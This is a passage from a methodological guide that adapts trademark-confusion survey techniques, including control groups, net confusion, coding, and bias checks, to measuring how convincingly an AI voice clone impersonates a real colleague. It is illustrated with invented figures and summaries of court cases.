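- "Please play this short clip and type the word you hear." (A neutral voice says one word, to check the sound.)

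For an advertisement, the equivalent questions would be which products people expect to buy soon and where they watch videos. Surveyors should also keep interviewers from choosing respondents who look promising. Swann describes a case in which a law firm sent an employee wearing the disputed shoes to a New York park to question passers-by who looked able to afford the plaintiff's more expensive ones. She had instructions to try to recruit as witnesses people who gave the "right" answer.

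Measuring how well respondents know Helen is harder here than in an ordinary detection experiment. Asking about her before the voicemail would put her name in their minds, and by the time they have heard it, the clone may already have reminded them of her. The evaluator could instead use company records of who works with whom, or run a separate survey several weeks earlier that asks respondents how well they know each of a dozen colleagues, including Helen.

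**Exposure.** Respondents should hear the voicemail as they would at work, through a phone and with the same background noise. The introduction can be short:

- "Please listen to this message as if you had found it on your work phone. You may play it again."

The survey doesn't mention AI at first, because Tom would get no such warning. At the end, everyone should learn that the message was AI-generated and that they mustn't pay anyone.

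The evaluator also has to decide whether the clone should say "Hi, it's Helen". If it does, many people will name Helen because they just heard her name, much as people read "Ever-Ready" off the packet. This is acceptable if the aim is to test whether employees would believe the complete message. To test whether people would identify the voice alone as Helen's, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't mention her name or show her name or number on the phone's display.

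Trademark surveyors disagree about whether respondents should keep the item in view while they answer. Swann would leave an expensive lamp in view, because buyers examine such things, but would remove a product that shoppers only glance at. By the same reasoning, respondents should be able to replay a voicemail and reread an email, but should hear a simulated live call only once.

A video that people scroll past needs a different approach. An evaluator could let people scroll through six short videos, remove the videos, and ask who appeared in each. Zeisel used a similar method with shoppers, showing them photographs of six grocery products, including a cooking spray called Pan-Lite, and then asking which brands they had seen. Of those who recalled a name for the spray, 45% said Pam, a better-known brand that was not in the photographs. Some would have said Pam whatever the spray was, so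 Zeisel also ran a control group.

**Questions.** The survey software should present one question at a time and prevent people from going back to change an answer.

1. Everyone: "Who, if anyone, do you think is speaking? If you don't know, please say so. Please don't guess." (Open answer, with a "don't know" button)
2. Everyone who gave an answer: "What makes you think so?" (Open answer)
3. Those who named or described a person: "Do you think this person spoke these words, did not speak them, or don't you know?"
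4. Everyone except those who said at question 3 that the person spoke the words: "Do you think anyone gave permission for their voice to be used in this message, do you think nobody did, or don't you know?" If somebody did: "Who?"
5. Those who have not yet named or described anyone: "Does the voice remind you of anyone? If so, who?"

The words "if anyone" in question 1 let people answer that it's a computer. Question 3 is necessary because "Helen" is an ambiguous answer. Anyone who named the Chicago company presumably meant that it made the lamp, but a listener may name Helen only because the voice is obviously meant to be hers.

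Question 4 suggests that somebody's voice may have been "used", and question 5 practically asks for a name, so both come last. The evaluator must never use the answers to them to change an answer to question 1. Otherwise, the evaluator would be treating respondents like the 48 people who didn't know who made the bulbs until a later question made them think of batteries.

For a written message, question 3 should ask whether the person wrote the words, and question 4 whether anyone allowed somebody else, or a computer program, to write on their behalf. Many managers have an assistant or an AI system draft their emails. A respondent who thinks that Helen approved a machine-written email may be just as willing to pay the supplier as one who thinks she typed it.

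### Coding the answers

Coders have to sort the open answers into countable categories. They should record each respondent's belief and stated reason separately. The table shows this coding for some invented answers.

| Answer | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Helen in finance. I'd know that voice anywhere." Says at question 3 that she spoke. | It is her | Voice |
| "The woman who runs the monthly budget call." Says that she spoke. | It is her, if only Helen runs that call | Voice or role |
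| "Helen, she says so at the start." Says that she spoke. | It is her | Name in the message |
| "A computer voice." Says at question 4 that Helen gave permission, because "they'd have to ask her". | She authorised it | Belief about the rules |
| "Helen, but it's obviously a scam." Says that she neither spoke nor gave permission. | It reminds me of her | Voice |
| "Helen." Doesn't know whether she spoke or gave permission. | Named, belief unclear | None given |
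| "Someone senior in accounts." | Not identified | Content |
| "Don't know." Says at question 5 that it sounds a little like Helen. | It reminds me of her, when prompted | Voice |

The budget-call answer follows the logic of the lamp survey, in which people could identify the battery company without knowing its name. A description should count if it fits only the target. "Someone senior in accounts" shouldn't count, because it could fit several people.

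The answer about permission is harder to interpret. A dog toy that copied Jack Daniel's packaging led to a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court in 2023. One survey respondent in that dispute assumed that the toy company needed permission. Justice Sotomayor warned that such answers may reflect a mistaken belief about the law. Swann disagrees, arguing that a parodist must make clear that the original company did not approve. An evaluator can report the share of people who gave this reason and show the total with and without them.

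The reasons people give are useful for interpreting a result, but they can't prove what caused it. People often don't know why they recognised something, and Swann quotes a warning from the survey expert Shari Diamond that people who are asked for a reason will search for a plausible one. A listener who says "the accent" may have reacted to the mention of an invoice. The evaluator needs a control group to find out what caused the answers. Coders also shouldn't do what the court did with the 53 people in Phoenix, which was to use a reason to reverse a clear answer.

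Coders should be blind, which means that they don't know which respondents heard the clone, who paid for the survey or what result the sponsor wants. The evaluator can prepare their work as follows:

1. Use answers from a pilot to write a codebook with a definition and an example for each category, and fix it before collecting the main data.
2. Combine the answers from all groups, remove anything that reveals the group, and shuffle them.
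3. Have two coders classify every answer independently.
4. Measure their agreement, then ask a third blind coder to settle the differences.
5. Keep the original answers and both sets of codes so that a critic can repeat the count.

Simple agreement can overstate how consistent two coders are, because coders who put most answers in one category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is calculated from how often each coder uses each category. If two coders agree on 90% of answers and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.83. A much lower figure usually means that the codebook is unclear. Even when kappa is high, the evaluator should check whether the disputed answers are concentrated on one boundary, such as between "it is her" and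 "it reminds me of her", because how those answers are coded can decide the result.

Suppose that 200 people hear the voicemail and the coders produce these invented totals.

| Belief | People |
|---|---|
| It is her | 70 |
| She authorised it | 16 |
| Named, belief unclear | 10 |
| It reminds me of her, unprompted | 10 |
| It reminds me of her, when prompted | 14 |
| Somebody else, or not identified | 30 |
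| Don't know | 50 |

The survey's confusion rate depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that listeners think Helen herself is speaking, the rate is 35%. For false endorsement it is 43%, because the 16 people who think she authorised the message also count. For recognition it is 53%, or 60% if it includes the people who thought of her only when question 5 prompted them. Excluding them seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "readily identifiable". The evaluator should choose which rate fits the claim before seeing the data, and must subtract the matching rate in the control group, because some people in that group will name Helen whatever they hear.

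## Building controls and calculating net confusion

An employee may name Helen because of what the voicemail says, or as a guess, without recognising anything in the voice. *Controls in Litigation Surveys*, an article by IMS Legal, a firm that runs surveys for lawsuits, gives the example of people who answer "Nike" when shown a picture of an athletic shoe just because they know that Nike makes them. If 46% of employees name Helen, we can't tell from that figure alone how many did so because of the clone. An evaluator could tell employees to judge only by the voice, but Diamond and colleagues expect this to work only partly.

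A control group deals with this problem. The evaluator randomly assigns respondents to hear either the clone or the matched message without Helen's features, and asks both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as how suspicious people are of voicemail, so any difference between their answers, apart from chance, must come from what they heard. This works even when the respondents are not a random sample of the population, although the result then describes only people like them. It does not work if the evaluator assigns the groups by department, for example by playing the clone to accounts and the control message to sales.

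Diamond and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a deceptive advertisement. If 40% of people who see it believe the false claim, and 8% of people who see a version without the claim do, the claim accounts for the difference of 32 percentage points. In a 2009 trademark case between CytoSport and Vital Pharmaceuticals, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group gave answers that counted as confused. Net confusion was 25.4 points, and about half of the apparent confusion was unrelated to the disputed feature. The comparison also helps when a question is leading, because both groups answer the same question, so its wording alone can't explain a difference between them.

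### What the control should share with the imitation

Diamond and colleagues' rule is that the control should share as many characteristics as possible with the disputed item, except the one whose influence the survey is testing. *Experimental Design and the Selection of Controls in Trademark and Deceptive Advertising* (Jacoby, 2002) shows how hard this rule can be to apply. The Indianapolis Colts, a football team that had left Baltimore ten years earlier, objected when a new team in another league called itself the Baltimore CFL Colts. The new team's shirts also had a horse's head, which the old team had no right to forbid. Jacoby, hired by the old team's side, therefore made control shirts that kept the horse's head and changed only "Colts" to "Horses".

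The appeals court disliked the name "Baltimore Horses" and suggested something more attractive, such as "Baltimore Leopards". Jacoby replies that pairing a leopard's name with a horse's head would have looked bizarre. The name would also have reminded fewer people of the Colts, which would have lowered the control group's score and helped the clients by raising net confusion.

Details that seem irrelevant can change the answers as well. Jacoby describes a survey in which people compared a packet of Equal with a packet of NutraSweet and said which contained more sweetener. The share who chose NutraSweet was 36% when the Equal packet had a picture of a coffee mug on it and 55% when it had a strawberry. A control voicemail should therefore match the clone's script, length, phone line, background noise and cloning software.

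Sometimes the control should share part of what the target complains about. Swann's history in The Trademark Reporter describes a lawsuit by the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness against a gym called 24/7 Tribeca Fitness. The chain's expert rejected a control that mentioned being open 24 hours a day, because the dispute was about "24 Hour". The court found the other side's argument for such a control compelling, since other gyms also used these words. Helen's accent is likewise shared by thousands of people. If the control speaker has a different accent, the survey will count people who react only to the accent as having recognised Helen.

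### Four controls for a cloned voice

A control is too weak if it differs from the imitation in more than the features that identify the target. Too few people in the control group will then name the target, so net confusion will be too high. A control is too close if it also has features that identify the target, which makes net confusion too low. The table compares four possible controls for Helen's voicemail.

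| Control | What it removes | Too weak if | Too close if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic synthetic voice reading the same script | Helen's voice, and often her accent, her apparent age and the realism of a clone | It is obviously a machine, or a man | The stock voice happens to resemble Helen's |
| A clone of a similar but unknown speaker | Only what is individual to Helen's voice | The speaker's age or accent differs, or the clone is of lower quality | The speaker sounds almost exactly like Helen |
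| Helen's clone with distinctive features altered | Only the altered features, such as her pitch or rhythm | The processing makes the voice sound artificial | People can still hear that it is Helen |
| The same words as text | The voice altogether | People guess less readily when they read than when they listen | The text includes Helen's name or favourite phrases |

The choice of control can affect net confusion more than the quality of the clone does. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 46% of the test group name Helen. If the control is a generic male voice, perhaps 3% of the control group will name her, and net confusion will be 43 points. With a clone of an unknown woman of Helen's age and accent, the control figure might be 14% and net confusion 32 points. With a woman who sounds very much like Helen, the figures might be 30% and 16 points. An unscrupulous evaluator could choose a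 control to get the result they want.

A clone of a similar but unknown speaker is usually the best main control, because it keeps the words, the accent and the sound of cloning the same. A survey in *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A.*, described in the appeals court opinions by Smith and Christen (2015), used much the same approach. The case concerned T-shirts that carried Bob Marley's picture without the permission of the company his children own. Interviewers questioned 509 people in shopping malls. The test group saw one of the shirts, and the control group saw a shirt with a picture of an unknown Black man with dreadlocks. When asked who had given permission for the shirt, 37% of the test group and 20% of the control group named Marley, "the person on the shirt", or his heirs or agents.

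In the control group, "the person on the shirt" was the unknown man. Many of the 20% probably believed that anybody pictured on a shirt must have agreed to it, and subtracting them removes the effect of that belief from the result. However, the category is too broad to show how many people thought of Marley specifically. Judge Smith's majority opinion held that such imprecision reduced the survey's weight but did not make it useless. In a survey about Helen, coders should separate "Helen gave permission" from "whoever is speaking gave permission".

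The control speaker must be unknown to the respondents as well as to the evaluator. Diamond and colleagues cite a case in which the court preferred a control brand with no obvious owner to one from a well-known company. If employees recognise the control voice as a former colleague's, they will name her instead of guessing Helen. A single unknown speaker may also happen to remind people of Helen, so it is safer to divide the control group among three or four speakers. Before the survey, a few people who know Helen should listen to the candidates so that the evaluator can exclude any who sound almost exactly like her. Strangers should rate how natural each candidate sounds compared with Helen's clone. The evaluator must choose the controls before seeing any of the main results.

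A generic voice is easier to get but is usually too weak a control. In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners took generic AI voices for human much less often than they did clones, and a respondent who hears an obvious machine may answer "a computer" instead of guessing a name. *Survey Says . . . Yes!*, by Harris and Eidem Heinze, describes a similar problem in a lawsuit between the snack bar makers KIND and Clif. KIND objected to a combination of packaging features, and its control wrapper had none of them. The survey found 15% net confusion, but the court gave it little weight because the results could not show which features had caused the confusion. A stock voice can also be too close to a real person's. In the Lovo case, actors alleged that they had heard their own voices sold under invented names.

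An evaluator can alter Helen's clone to find out which features make people think of her. Adidas used a similar approach in a dispute over striped shoes. One control was the disputed shoe without the disputed elements, and the other was the same altered shoe with stripes added, so comparing the two isolated the effect of the stripes. The evaluator could likewise change the clone's pitch in one version and its rhythm in another.

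The risk is that the control stays too similar to the original. In a lawsuit over the red wax that drips down the neck of Maker's Mark bourbon bottles, a rival's survey used a control bottle with red wax but no drips. The court thought this bottle might itself have confused people. A slightly altered clone of Helen might also confuse people, while a heavily altered one may sound so strange that it is another weak control.

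The evaluator could give the control group a transcript, which shows how often the words alone make people think of Helen. IMS Legal points out that subtraction is valid only between answers to the same question, and "Who is speaking?" makes no sense for a written message, so the evaluator could ask both groups "Who, if anyone, do you think left this message?" Because a transcript also hides the speaker's sex and accent, it changes more than Helen's identity and works better as an additional control than as the only one.

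Jacoby recommends strong controls, meaning controls whose errors, if any, work against the side that commissioned the survey. For someone suing over a clone, this means a control close to the target, which keeps net confusion low. But a developer who wants to show that its product can't impersonate people should use a control less like the target, because a close one would make the product look safer than it is.

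### Control questions

Surveyors can also ask everyone a control question instead of giving a separate group a control item. When the makers of Teflon had to show that the public regarded the word as a brand name, they asked survey respondents to classify several words. Diamond and colleagues report that 68% called Teflon a brand name, compared with 75% for Jell-O, which was certainly a brand, and 13% for aspirin. The two comparison words showed that respondents understood the task, and Teflon's score was much closer to Jell-O's than to aspirin's.

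For voices, each employee could hear three messages in random order: Helen's clone, a clone of an unknown woman and a genuine recording of another well-known colleague. The survey would be cheaper because each person would judge all three. But one voice can affect how people judge the next. Someone who has just recognised a colleague may expect to recognise the other speakers too, and will have had time to compare a real voice with a clone. Separate groups are therefore better for the Eveready format.

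In the Squirt format, the other items in the line-up can act as controls, but only if they are plausible matches. In a dispute over handbags decorated with silver hearts, the plaintiff showed people four of its own bags, then the disputed bag and three others, and asked which of the second set came from the same company. It argued that the three undisputed bags served as the control. According to Harris and Eidem Heinze, the court rejected the survey because only the disputed bag had the plaintiff's colours and silver hearts, so people could pick the most obvious match. A separate control group, shown the same line-up with a different item in place of the disputed one, would have helped to reveal this problem.

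### A proposed survey about an AI-made song

"Heart on My Sleeve" spread online in 2023 with AI-made vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom took part. IMS Legal's *Consumer Surveys, AI-Generated Music, and Artist Identity* (2023) proposes a confusion survey about the song but reports no results. The firm sells such surveys. Respondents would be hip-hop, R&B or pop listeners. The test group would hear the original song, and the control group would hear a version with different vocal characteristics and altered references to the artists. Both groups would say who they believed wrote or performed it.

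The proposal applies the usual trademark method sensibly, but its control changes both the voice and the references in the lyrics. If more people in the test group named Drake, either change could be the reason. Four groups would separate these effects. The figures below are invented.

| Share naming Drake | Original references | Altered references |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 60% | 45% |
| Altered voice | 25% | 10% |

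The two-group survey would compare 60% with 10% and report 50 points of net confusion. The four groups show that the voice adds 35 points whether or not the references are there, and the references add 15, so only 35 of the 50 points measure how well the system imitated the voice.

The song's fame could also affect the answers. People who remember the news reports might recognise the tune of the altered version and name Drake, which would make the control too close to the original. Others might know that the original was AI-made and answer accordingly. The evaluator could ask at the end whether respondents had heard the song before, and report the results for those who hadn't. Asking separately who wrote the song and who performed it would also help, since a listener could believe that Drake sang somebody else's song.

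### Adding a group that hears the real person

A control group shows how often people name Helen when her voice is absent, but not how often they would name her if she had left the message herself. To measure that, an evaluator can play a third group a recording of Helen reading the same script over the same phone line.

A court accepted a similar check in a case about luxury watches. People saw a photograph of a watch for ten seconds, and the defendant objected that nobody notices a watch that way in real life. But people correctly identified both control watches, a Timex and a Movado. According to Harris and Eidem Heinze, this persuaded the court that ten seconds was long enough to take in both the brand name and the design.

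Suppose that the evaluator assigns 300 employees to each group, counts everyone who believes that Helen herself is speaking, and gets these invented results.

| Group | What they hear | Believe it is Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A clone of an unknown woman of similar age and accent | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| Test | The clone of Helen | 138 of 300 (46%) |
| Real voice | Helen reading the same script | 246 of 300 (82%) |

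Net confusion is 46 − 14 = 32 points. Because another random division of the employees would give a slightly different result, the evaluator should also report an interval. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is the square root of (0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 300) + (0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 300), or about 0.035. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 39 points. This calculation requires each employee to answer once and independently of the others. Clustered answers, such as several from one person, usually make the interval wider.

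Helen's real recording raised the figure from 14% to 82%, an increase of 68 points. The clone raised it by 32 points, so it had 47% (32 ÷ 68) of the effect that her real voice had on this audience with this script. Allowing for chance in all three groups, the plausible range is roughly 38% to 56%. The 47% is not the share of employees the clone fooled, or a measure of how much of Helen's voice it reproduced.

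The third group's results can change how we interpret the same clone. If only 50% had recognised the real Helen, perhaps because many employees rarely spoke to her, the clone would have covered 32 of the 36 points in the gap, or 89%. This share also depends on the control. With the control that 30% of people took for Helen, the clone in the original example would cover only 31% of the gap.

If the target is a celebrity who won't record the script, the evaluator may have to use an existing recording with different words. Some of the difference between the real voice and the clone could then come from the words. A recording from a noisy interview would also make the real person harder to recognise, which would make the clone look better by comparison.

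### When subtraction misleads

Subtraction removes the effect of guesses and other irrelevant influences only if they are about equally common in both groups. Random assignment makes the people in the two groups similar, but one recording may still prompt more guesses than the other. Employees who hear a natural voice may try harder to name someone than those who hear a robotic one. If so, some of the supposed net confusion will be extra guessing. Asking everyone how natural the voice sounded can help reveal this problem.

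The same net figure can also represent effects of different sizes. Suppose the clone raises the share naming Helen from 10% to 40% in one office, and from 50% to 80% in another. Net confusion is 30 points in both. In the first office, the clone fooled a third of the 90% who would not have named her on hearing the control (30 ÷ 90). In the second, it fooled 60% of the corresponding 50% (30 ÷ 50). The general formula is (test − control) ÷ (100 − control), with all figures in per cent, which gives 37% for the 300-person example. It assumes that everyone who would name Helen on hearing the control would also name her on hearing the clone.

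That assumption can fail, because a clone may convince some people and alert others. In a hypothetical test with 100 employees who barely know Helen and 100 close colleagues, 10 of those who barely know her might name her when they hear the control, and 50 when they hear the clone. The close colleagues may expect a message about invoices to come from Helen, so 40 of them name her when they hear the control, but only 20 do when they hear a clone that isn't quite right. Across both groups, the share naming her rises from 25% to 35%. Net confusion is therefore 10 points overall, but 40 points among those who barely know her and -20 among close colleagues, so evaluators should also report it separately by how well people know the target.

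The uncorrected figure is sometimes more useful. A company that wants to know how many employees would believe this voicemail should look at the 46%, since the loss from a fraudulent payment is the same whether the employee recognised the voice or guessed. The control group's 14% should also concern the company, because these people attributed the message to Helen without hearing an imitation of her.

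### What courts have treated as enough

US courts have no official percentage at which confusion becomes unlawful, but many treat about 15% as a rough minimum. The legal blog Written Description (2019) reports a talk by the lawyer David Bernstein, who traced the figure to older cases. In a 1976 case, 15% of people surveyed thought the distiller of Beefeater gin sponsored a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. The appeals court refused to call 15% small when the people at risk of confusion included everyone who goes to restaurants, and added that the necessary percentage could vary from case to case. In 1980 another appeals court found a high possibility of confusion when about 15% of people associated a Texon sign with Exxon.

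Bernstein pointed out that many of these older decisions came before surveyors regularly used controls, so the 15% was raw confusion. In the invented voicemail survey, the control group alone reached 14%, so an evaluator without a control could have come within a point of the traditional figure using a voice that had nothing to do with Helen. Written Description raises but does not answer the question of whether 7% net confusion today should be at least as persuasive as 15% raw confusion was then.

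Later practice doesn't settle the question. Jacoby says that many courts apply the 15% to net confusion, except where health or safety is at stake, and recommends that a control ideally score below 10%. Swann has suggested that less than 10% net confusion should be enough in an Eveready survey, but admits knowing of no case law that supports this. The court in the KIND case gave little weight to a net figure of exactly 15%, partly because the control was poor. In the Marley case, net confusion was 17 points, but the court also considered how well known Marley was, how carefully people buy cheap T-shirts and whether the sellers intended to confuse them. Smith stressed in the opinion that such a list of factors is "not a score-card".

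These percentages help a court decide whether a product misleads enough of its public to justify a remedy. The law professor Barton Beebe, on the same panel as Bernstein, argued that the interests of people who are not confused must also be weighed. Measuring AI capability involves no such weighing, and harm may require fooling very few people. A fraudster who leaves the voicemail for 1,000 employees may need only one of them to pay, so 5% could be disastrous.

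A low figure doesn't prove that the system is a poor imitator either. Even a perfect clone of a little-known target might score only 12%, below the 15% level, while a perfect clone of a famous broadcaster might score 90%. Evaluators who need a pass mark should therefore set it for a stated kind of target, judge and control, and compare the clone with the real voice as well as with the control.

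## Biases in confusion surveys and how to detect them

Even with a well-chosen control, the way questions are asked or answered can bias a survey's results. A bias is an error that pushes answers in one direction, so questioning more people doesn't reduce it. Some biases make people name the target too often and others too rarely, and subtracting the control group's result removes only some of these biases.

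### Questions that suggest an answer

A leading question hints at the answer the surveyor expects. Swann, in The Trademark Reporter, cites a survey that asked whether the video game Donkey Kong had the approval of the people who produce the King Kong films. An appeals court held that the question suggested its own answer.

The list of options can also hint at an answer. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey about a shampoo commercial that mentioned tests with 900 women, each of whom had tried only one brand. Respondents had to say how many different brands each woman had tried, choosing from "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five or more". Of those who answered, 95% chose two or more. The commercial may have misled some of them, but four of the five options were wrong in the same direction, and the word "different" also implied more than one. Nobody asked an open version of the question,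 so we can't tell how much of the 95% came from the wording.

"Which of your colleagues left this message?" has the same fault, because it rules out strangers and machines. Offering a list of names would be worse. In another survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, 62% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list of five answers about what children most need to learn, but only 5% gave that answer to an open question. An evaluator can test for leading wording by randomly splitting a pilot sample in half and giving each half a different version of the question. If the share naming Helen differs much between the halves, the wording is producing some of the answers.

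Yes-saying is the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. It affects yes/no questions such as "Is this Helen?", as well as true/false and agree/disagree questions. Diamond and colleagues report that it inflated agreement by about 10% across a number of studies. To detect it, the evaluator can ask a random half of the respondents "Is this Helen?" and the other half "Is this somebody other than Helen?" If 45% of the first half and 65% of the second say yes, the total is 110%. Because the halves differ only by chance, at least about 10% of respondents would have said yes to both questions.

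### Showing two items together

People who are shown two products and asked whether the products are connected can easily guess what the survey is about. Some then give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. It usually raises the confusion rate, and the Squirt format is more prone to it than the Eveready format. In a lawsuit between the publishers Simon & Schuster and Dove Audio, a Squirt survey found 36% confusion and an Eveready survey found 6.6%. The surveys may also have differed in other ways, and the court gave little weight to either.

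Hiding the disputed item in a line-up makes the survey's purpose less obvious, but a badly chosen line-up can bias the answers. Swann cites research on police line-ups in which witnesses tended to pick whoever looked most like the offender relative to the others present. In a dispute over food processors, the defendant's machine was the only one of five without a feeding chute, and the judge compared it to a bearded man in a line-up of clean-shaven ones. A voice clone can stand out in the same way if the other voices are badly chosen.

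Playing the voices one at a time, with a separate question after each, encourages respondents to compare each voice with their memory of Helen's. The evaluator can also ask at the end what respondents thought the survey was testing. If those who guessed correctly matched the clone to Helen much more often than the rest, a demand effect is a likely reason, although attentive respondents may be better at both guessing the purpose and recognizing the voice.

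### The order of questions and options

Diamond and colleagues report that people who read a list of options tend to favour the first, while people who hear the list tend to favour the last. These effects are usually small, but no formula can correct for them afterwards, so surveyors should randomise the order.

Earlier questions can also influence later ones. In a dispute between two drug companies, a survey first asked doctors whether they prescribed particular drugs and then what came to mind when they heard the letters "XL". The court found that the first question had led them to think of the name of a drug rather than the meaning "long acting". Asking employees whether they approve payments could make them expect a message from the finance director, so the draft questionnaire hides that task in a list. To check for this effect, the evaluator can move the screening question to the end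 for a random part of the sample. In a Squirt survey, the evaluator should also compare the clone's results when it plays first and when it plays last.

### The most famous person who fits

Swann argues that people tend to name a dominant brand almost regardless of what they see. In a 1964 case about Cadillac boats, a survey asked what else the boats' maker produced, and many people said cars. One of them had just said "I have no idea" when asked who made the boats. Swann believes the same tendency inflated the battery answers in the Eveready lamp survey, which had no control group.

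A suitable control can reveal how often respondents name a well-known company regardless of which service they are shown. When Facebook opposed the registration of the name FACEMAIL, its survey expert used THINKMAIL as the control. Anybody who names Facebook in response to every new internet service would presumably have named it for THINKMAIL too.

In an impersonation survey, people may guess the most famous person who fits. Someone who hears an elderly Englishman narrate a film about penguins may well say "David Attenborough" even if the voice sounds little like his. This makes a clone of Attenborough look more convincing than it is, and a clone of a lesser-known narrator look less convincing, because some listeners will name Attenborough instead. To detect this bias, the evaluator should use an unknown elderly Englishman reading the same script as a control, and should list the wrong names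 as well as count the right ones. If listeners often name the same celebrity for both the clone and the control, they are probably matching a type of voice.

Critics have also made the opposite objection to the Eveready format, that it misses confusion with brands people don't readily think of. Poret's test of Kixx snack bars was one of three that examined this, all reported in a 2019 article in The Trademark Reporter. For each of three product categories, 300 buyers listed every brand they could think of. Only 3% named Kix, 5.3% named Fila among athletic shoes, and 6.3% named Fanta among soft drinks. Separate groups of 200 then saw an invented product, such as Fanta juice or Pheela athletic shoes, and said what else they thought its maker sold and which other companies it had links with. Between 25% and 56% gave an answer that Poret counted as confusion with the original brand.

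The survey consultants Bruce Isaacson and Keith Botner replied in The Trademark Reporter in 2021 that Poret had measured the wrong kind of familiarity. They asked 571 people to name brands and to say which brands on a list they had heard of. Most people recognised all three of Poret's brands. Isaacson and Botner then tested three brands that fewer people recognised, showing each invented product, such as Jones juice, to 100 people. The table combines their awareness figures with the confusion rates from both studies.

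| Original brand | Named without a prompt | Recognised from a list | Confusion in the Eveready survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta | 27.5% | 93.0% | 56.0% (Poret) |
| Fila | 8.4% | 78.9% | 30.5% (Poret) |
| Kix | 3.9% | 79.5% | 25.0% (Poret) |
| Jones | 3.0% | 35.5% | 18.0% (Isaacson and Botner) |
| PF Flyers | 0.6% | 30.1% | 5.0% (Isaacson and Botner) |
| Maypo | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% (Isaacson and Botner) |

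Isaacson and Botner conclude that the Eveready format's ability to detect confusion depends on whether people recognize a brand from a list, not on whether they recall it unprompted. Recognition plausibly matters, since people can hardly confuse a product with a brand they have never heard of. But the data don't show that unprompted recall matters less. In the table, the brands rank in the same order on confusion as on unprompted recall, while Kix and Fila swap places on recognition. Six brands are too few to separate the two explanations.

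Neither study used a control group. Poret argues that this doesn't matter when the question is whether the format finds too little confusion. However, Poret's study counted as confused anyone who said that the maker of Kixx snack bars also made cereal, which is a reasonable guess about any maker of snack bars. Such guesses would not be evidence of confusion with Kix. Isaacson and Botner's 18% for Jones has the same weakness, because it includes people who only mentioned soda.

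For a voice, the comparable check is the pilot test with a genuine recording. Asking whether people have heard of Helen is not enough, because people who know her name may hardly know her voice.

### Guesses that look like beliefs

Some people answer a question even when they have no opinion, which the political scientist Jon Krosnick calls "mental coin-flipping". A "don't know" option helps, and Diamond and colleagues report that offering it explicitly commonly increases its use by 20% to 25%. A stricter method first asks whether respondents have any idea who is speaking, and asks for a name only if they say yes. This removes more guesses but discourages some people who do have an opinion, especially if they suspect that saying no will let them skip a difficult question.

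Many survey answers are still guesses even when respondents can choose "don't know." Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, measured how many by asking respondents how confident they were. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

Their Squirt experiment used two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose bottles both had pictures of lips. Participants saw the bottles side by side and answered whether both came from the same company. In a group of 102 people, 24.5% said "same company", 66.7% said "different companies" and 8.8% said "don't know". Those who had chosen an answer then said whether they were guessing or thought it somewhat likely, very likely or definitely true.

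Only 15.7% of the group thought it very likely or definite that the company was the same, and 2% chose "definitely". Half of the group didn't know, were guessing or thought their answer only somewhat likely. When the nine people who had said "don't know" were pressed for an answer, six leaned towards "same company". Counting those six as confused would have raised the confusion rate from 24.5% to 30.4%, which shows how much pressing people who say "don't know" can increase the result.

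A second group of 99 people answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies". Of them, 35.4% chose one of the three "same company" points, but only 19.2% chose "very likely" or "definitely".

The Eveready experiment produced a much larger drop. Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser, had opposed registering WINEBUD as a name for wine, and its expert had found 24% confusion among 400 people. Beebe and colleagues asked 1,034 wine buyers similar questions about who made WINEBUD and which companies were linked to it or had approved it. The expert's definition counted people as confused if they named Anheuser-Busch or one of its brands at least once, and 183 people (17.7%) did. When asked how likely their answer was to be correct, 81 of the 183 said they were just guessing, 64 said "somewhat likely", 36 said "very likely" and two said "definitely".

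| Experiment | Confused by the usual count | Confused and at least "very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Squirt, with a follow-up question | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Squirt, with a seven-point scale | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Eveready, with follow-up questions | 17.7% | 3.7% |

Asking respondents how confident they are doesn't always make confusion disappear. Beebe and colleagues describe a survey from a case that Coca-Cola won in 1921. The psychologist Richard Paynter showed people a list of names that included Coca-Cola, then asked them to pick out the names they had seen from a longer list that contained "Chero-Cola" instead. Of the 28% who mistook Chero-Cola for Coca-Cola, about 82% were "absolutely certain".

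Beebe and colleagues recommend that courts count only the people in the top two categories, because weak beliefs are less likely to affect what people buy and because a plaintiff must show that confusion is more likely than not. This seems too strict, because someone who is 65% sure could reasonably choose "somewhat likely" over "very likely". The experiments also had no control stimuli, so the figures in the last column are not net confusion.

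Even a weak belief that an impersonation is real can cause harm. If Tom thinks the message is probably from Helen, he may pay the supplier to avoid annoying her, or he may ring her to check. The evaluator should therefore report every level of confidence and ask the same question of the group that hears the real Helen. If half the people who correctly identify her are only somewhat sure, similar doubts about the clone don't count against it.

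Weakly held answers may also change from one survey to the next. When Beebe and colleagues repeated another expert's survey about whether "Pretzel Crisps" was a brand name, 27% said it was, compared with 55% in the original. The two surveys' results for six comparison names were much closer. They suspect that uncertainty explains the difference but can't prove it. An evaluator could check for this by asking some respondents the same question again a week later.

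### Distracted and suspicious respondents

Online surveys attract some people who want the payment but don't want to do the task. Beebe and colleagues removed 30 people from the WINEBUD experiment who had typed numbers, pasted in long passages of text or entered the name of the lawsuit, presumably after searching for it. In a case involving Paycom, a software company, a court criticised an expert for keeping people whose explanations included "cool" and "LOL".

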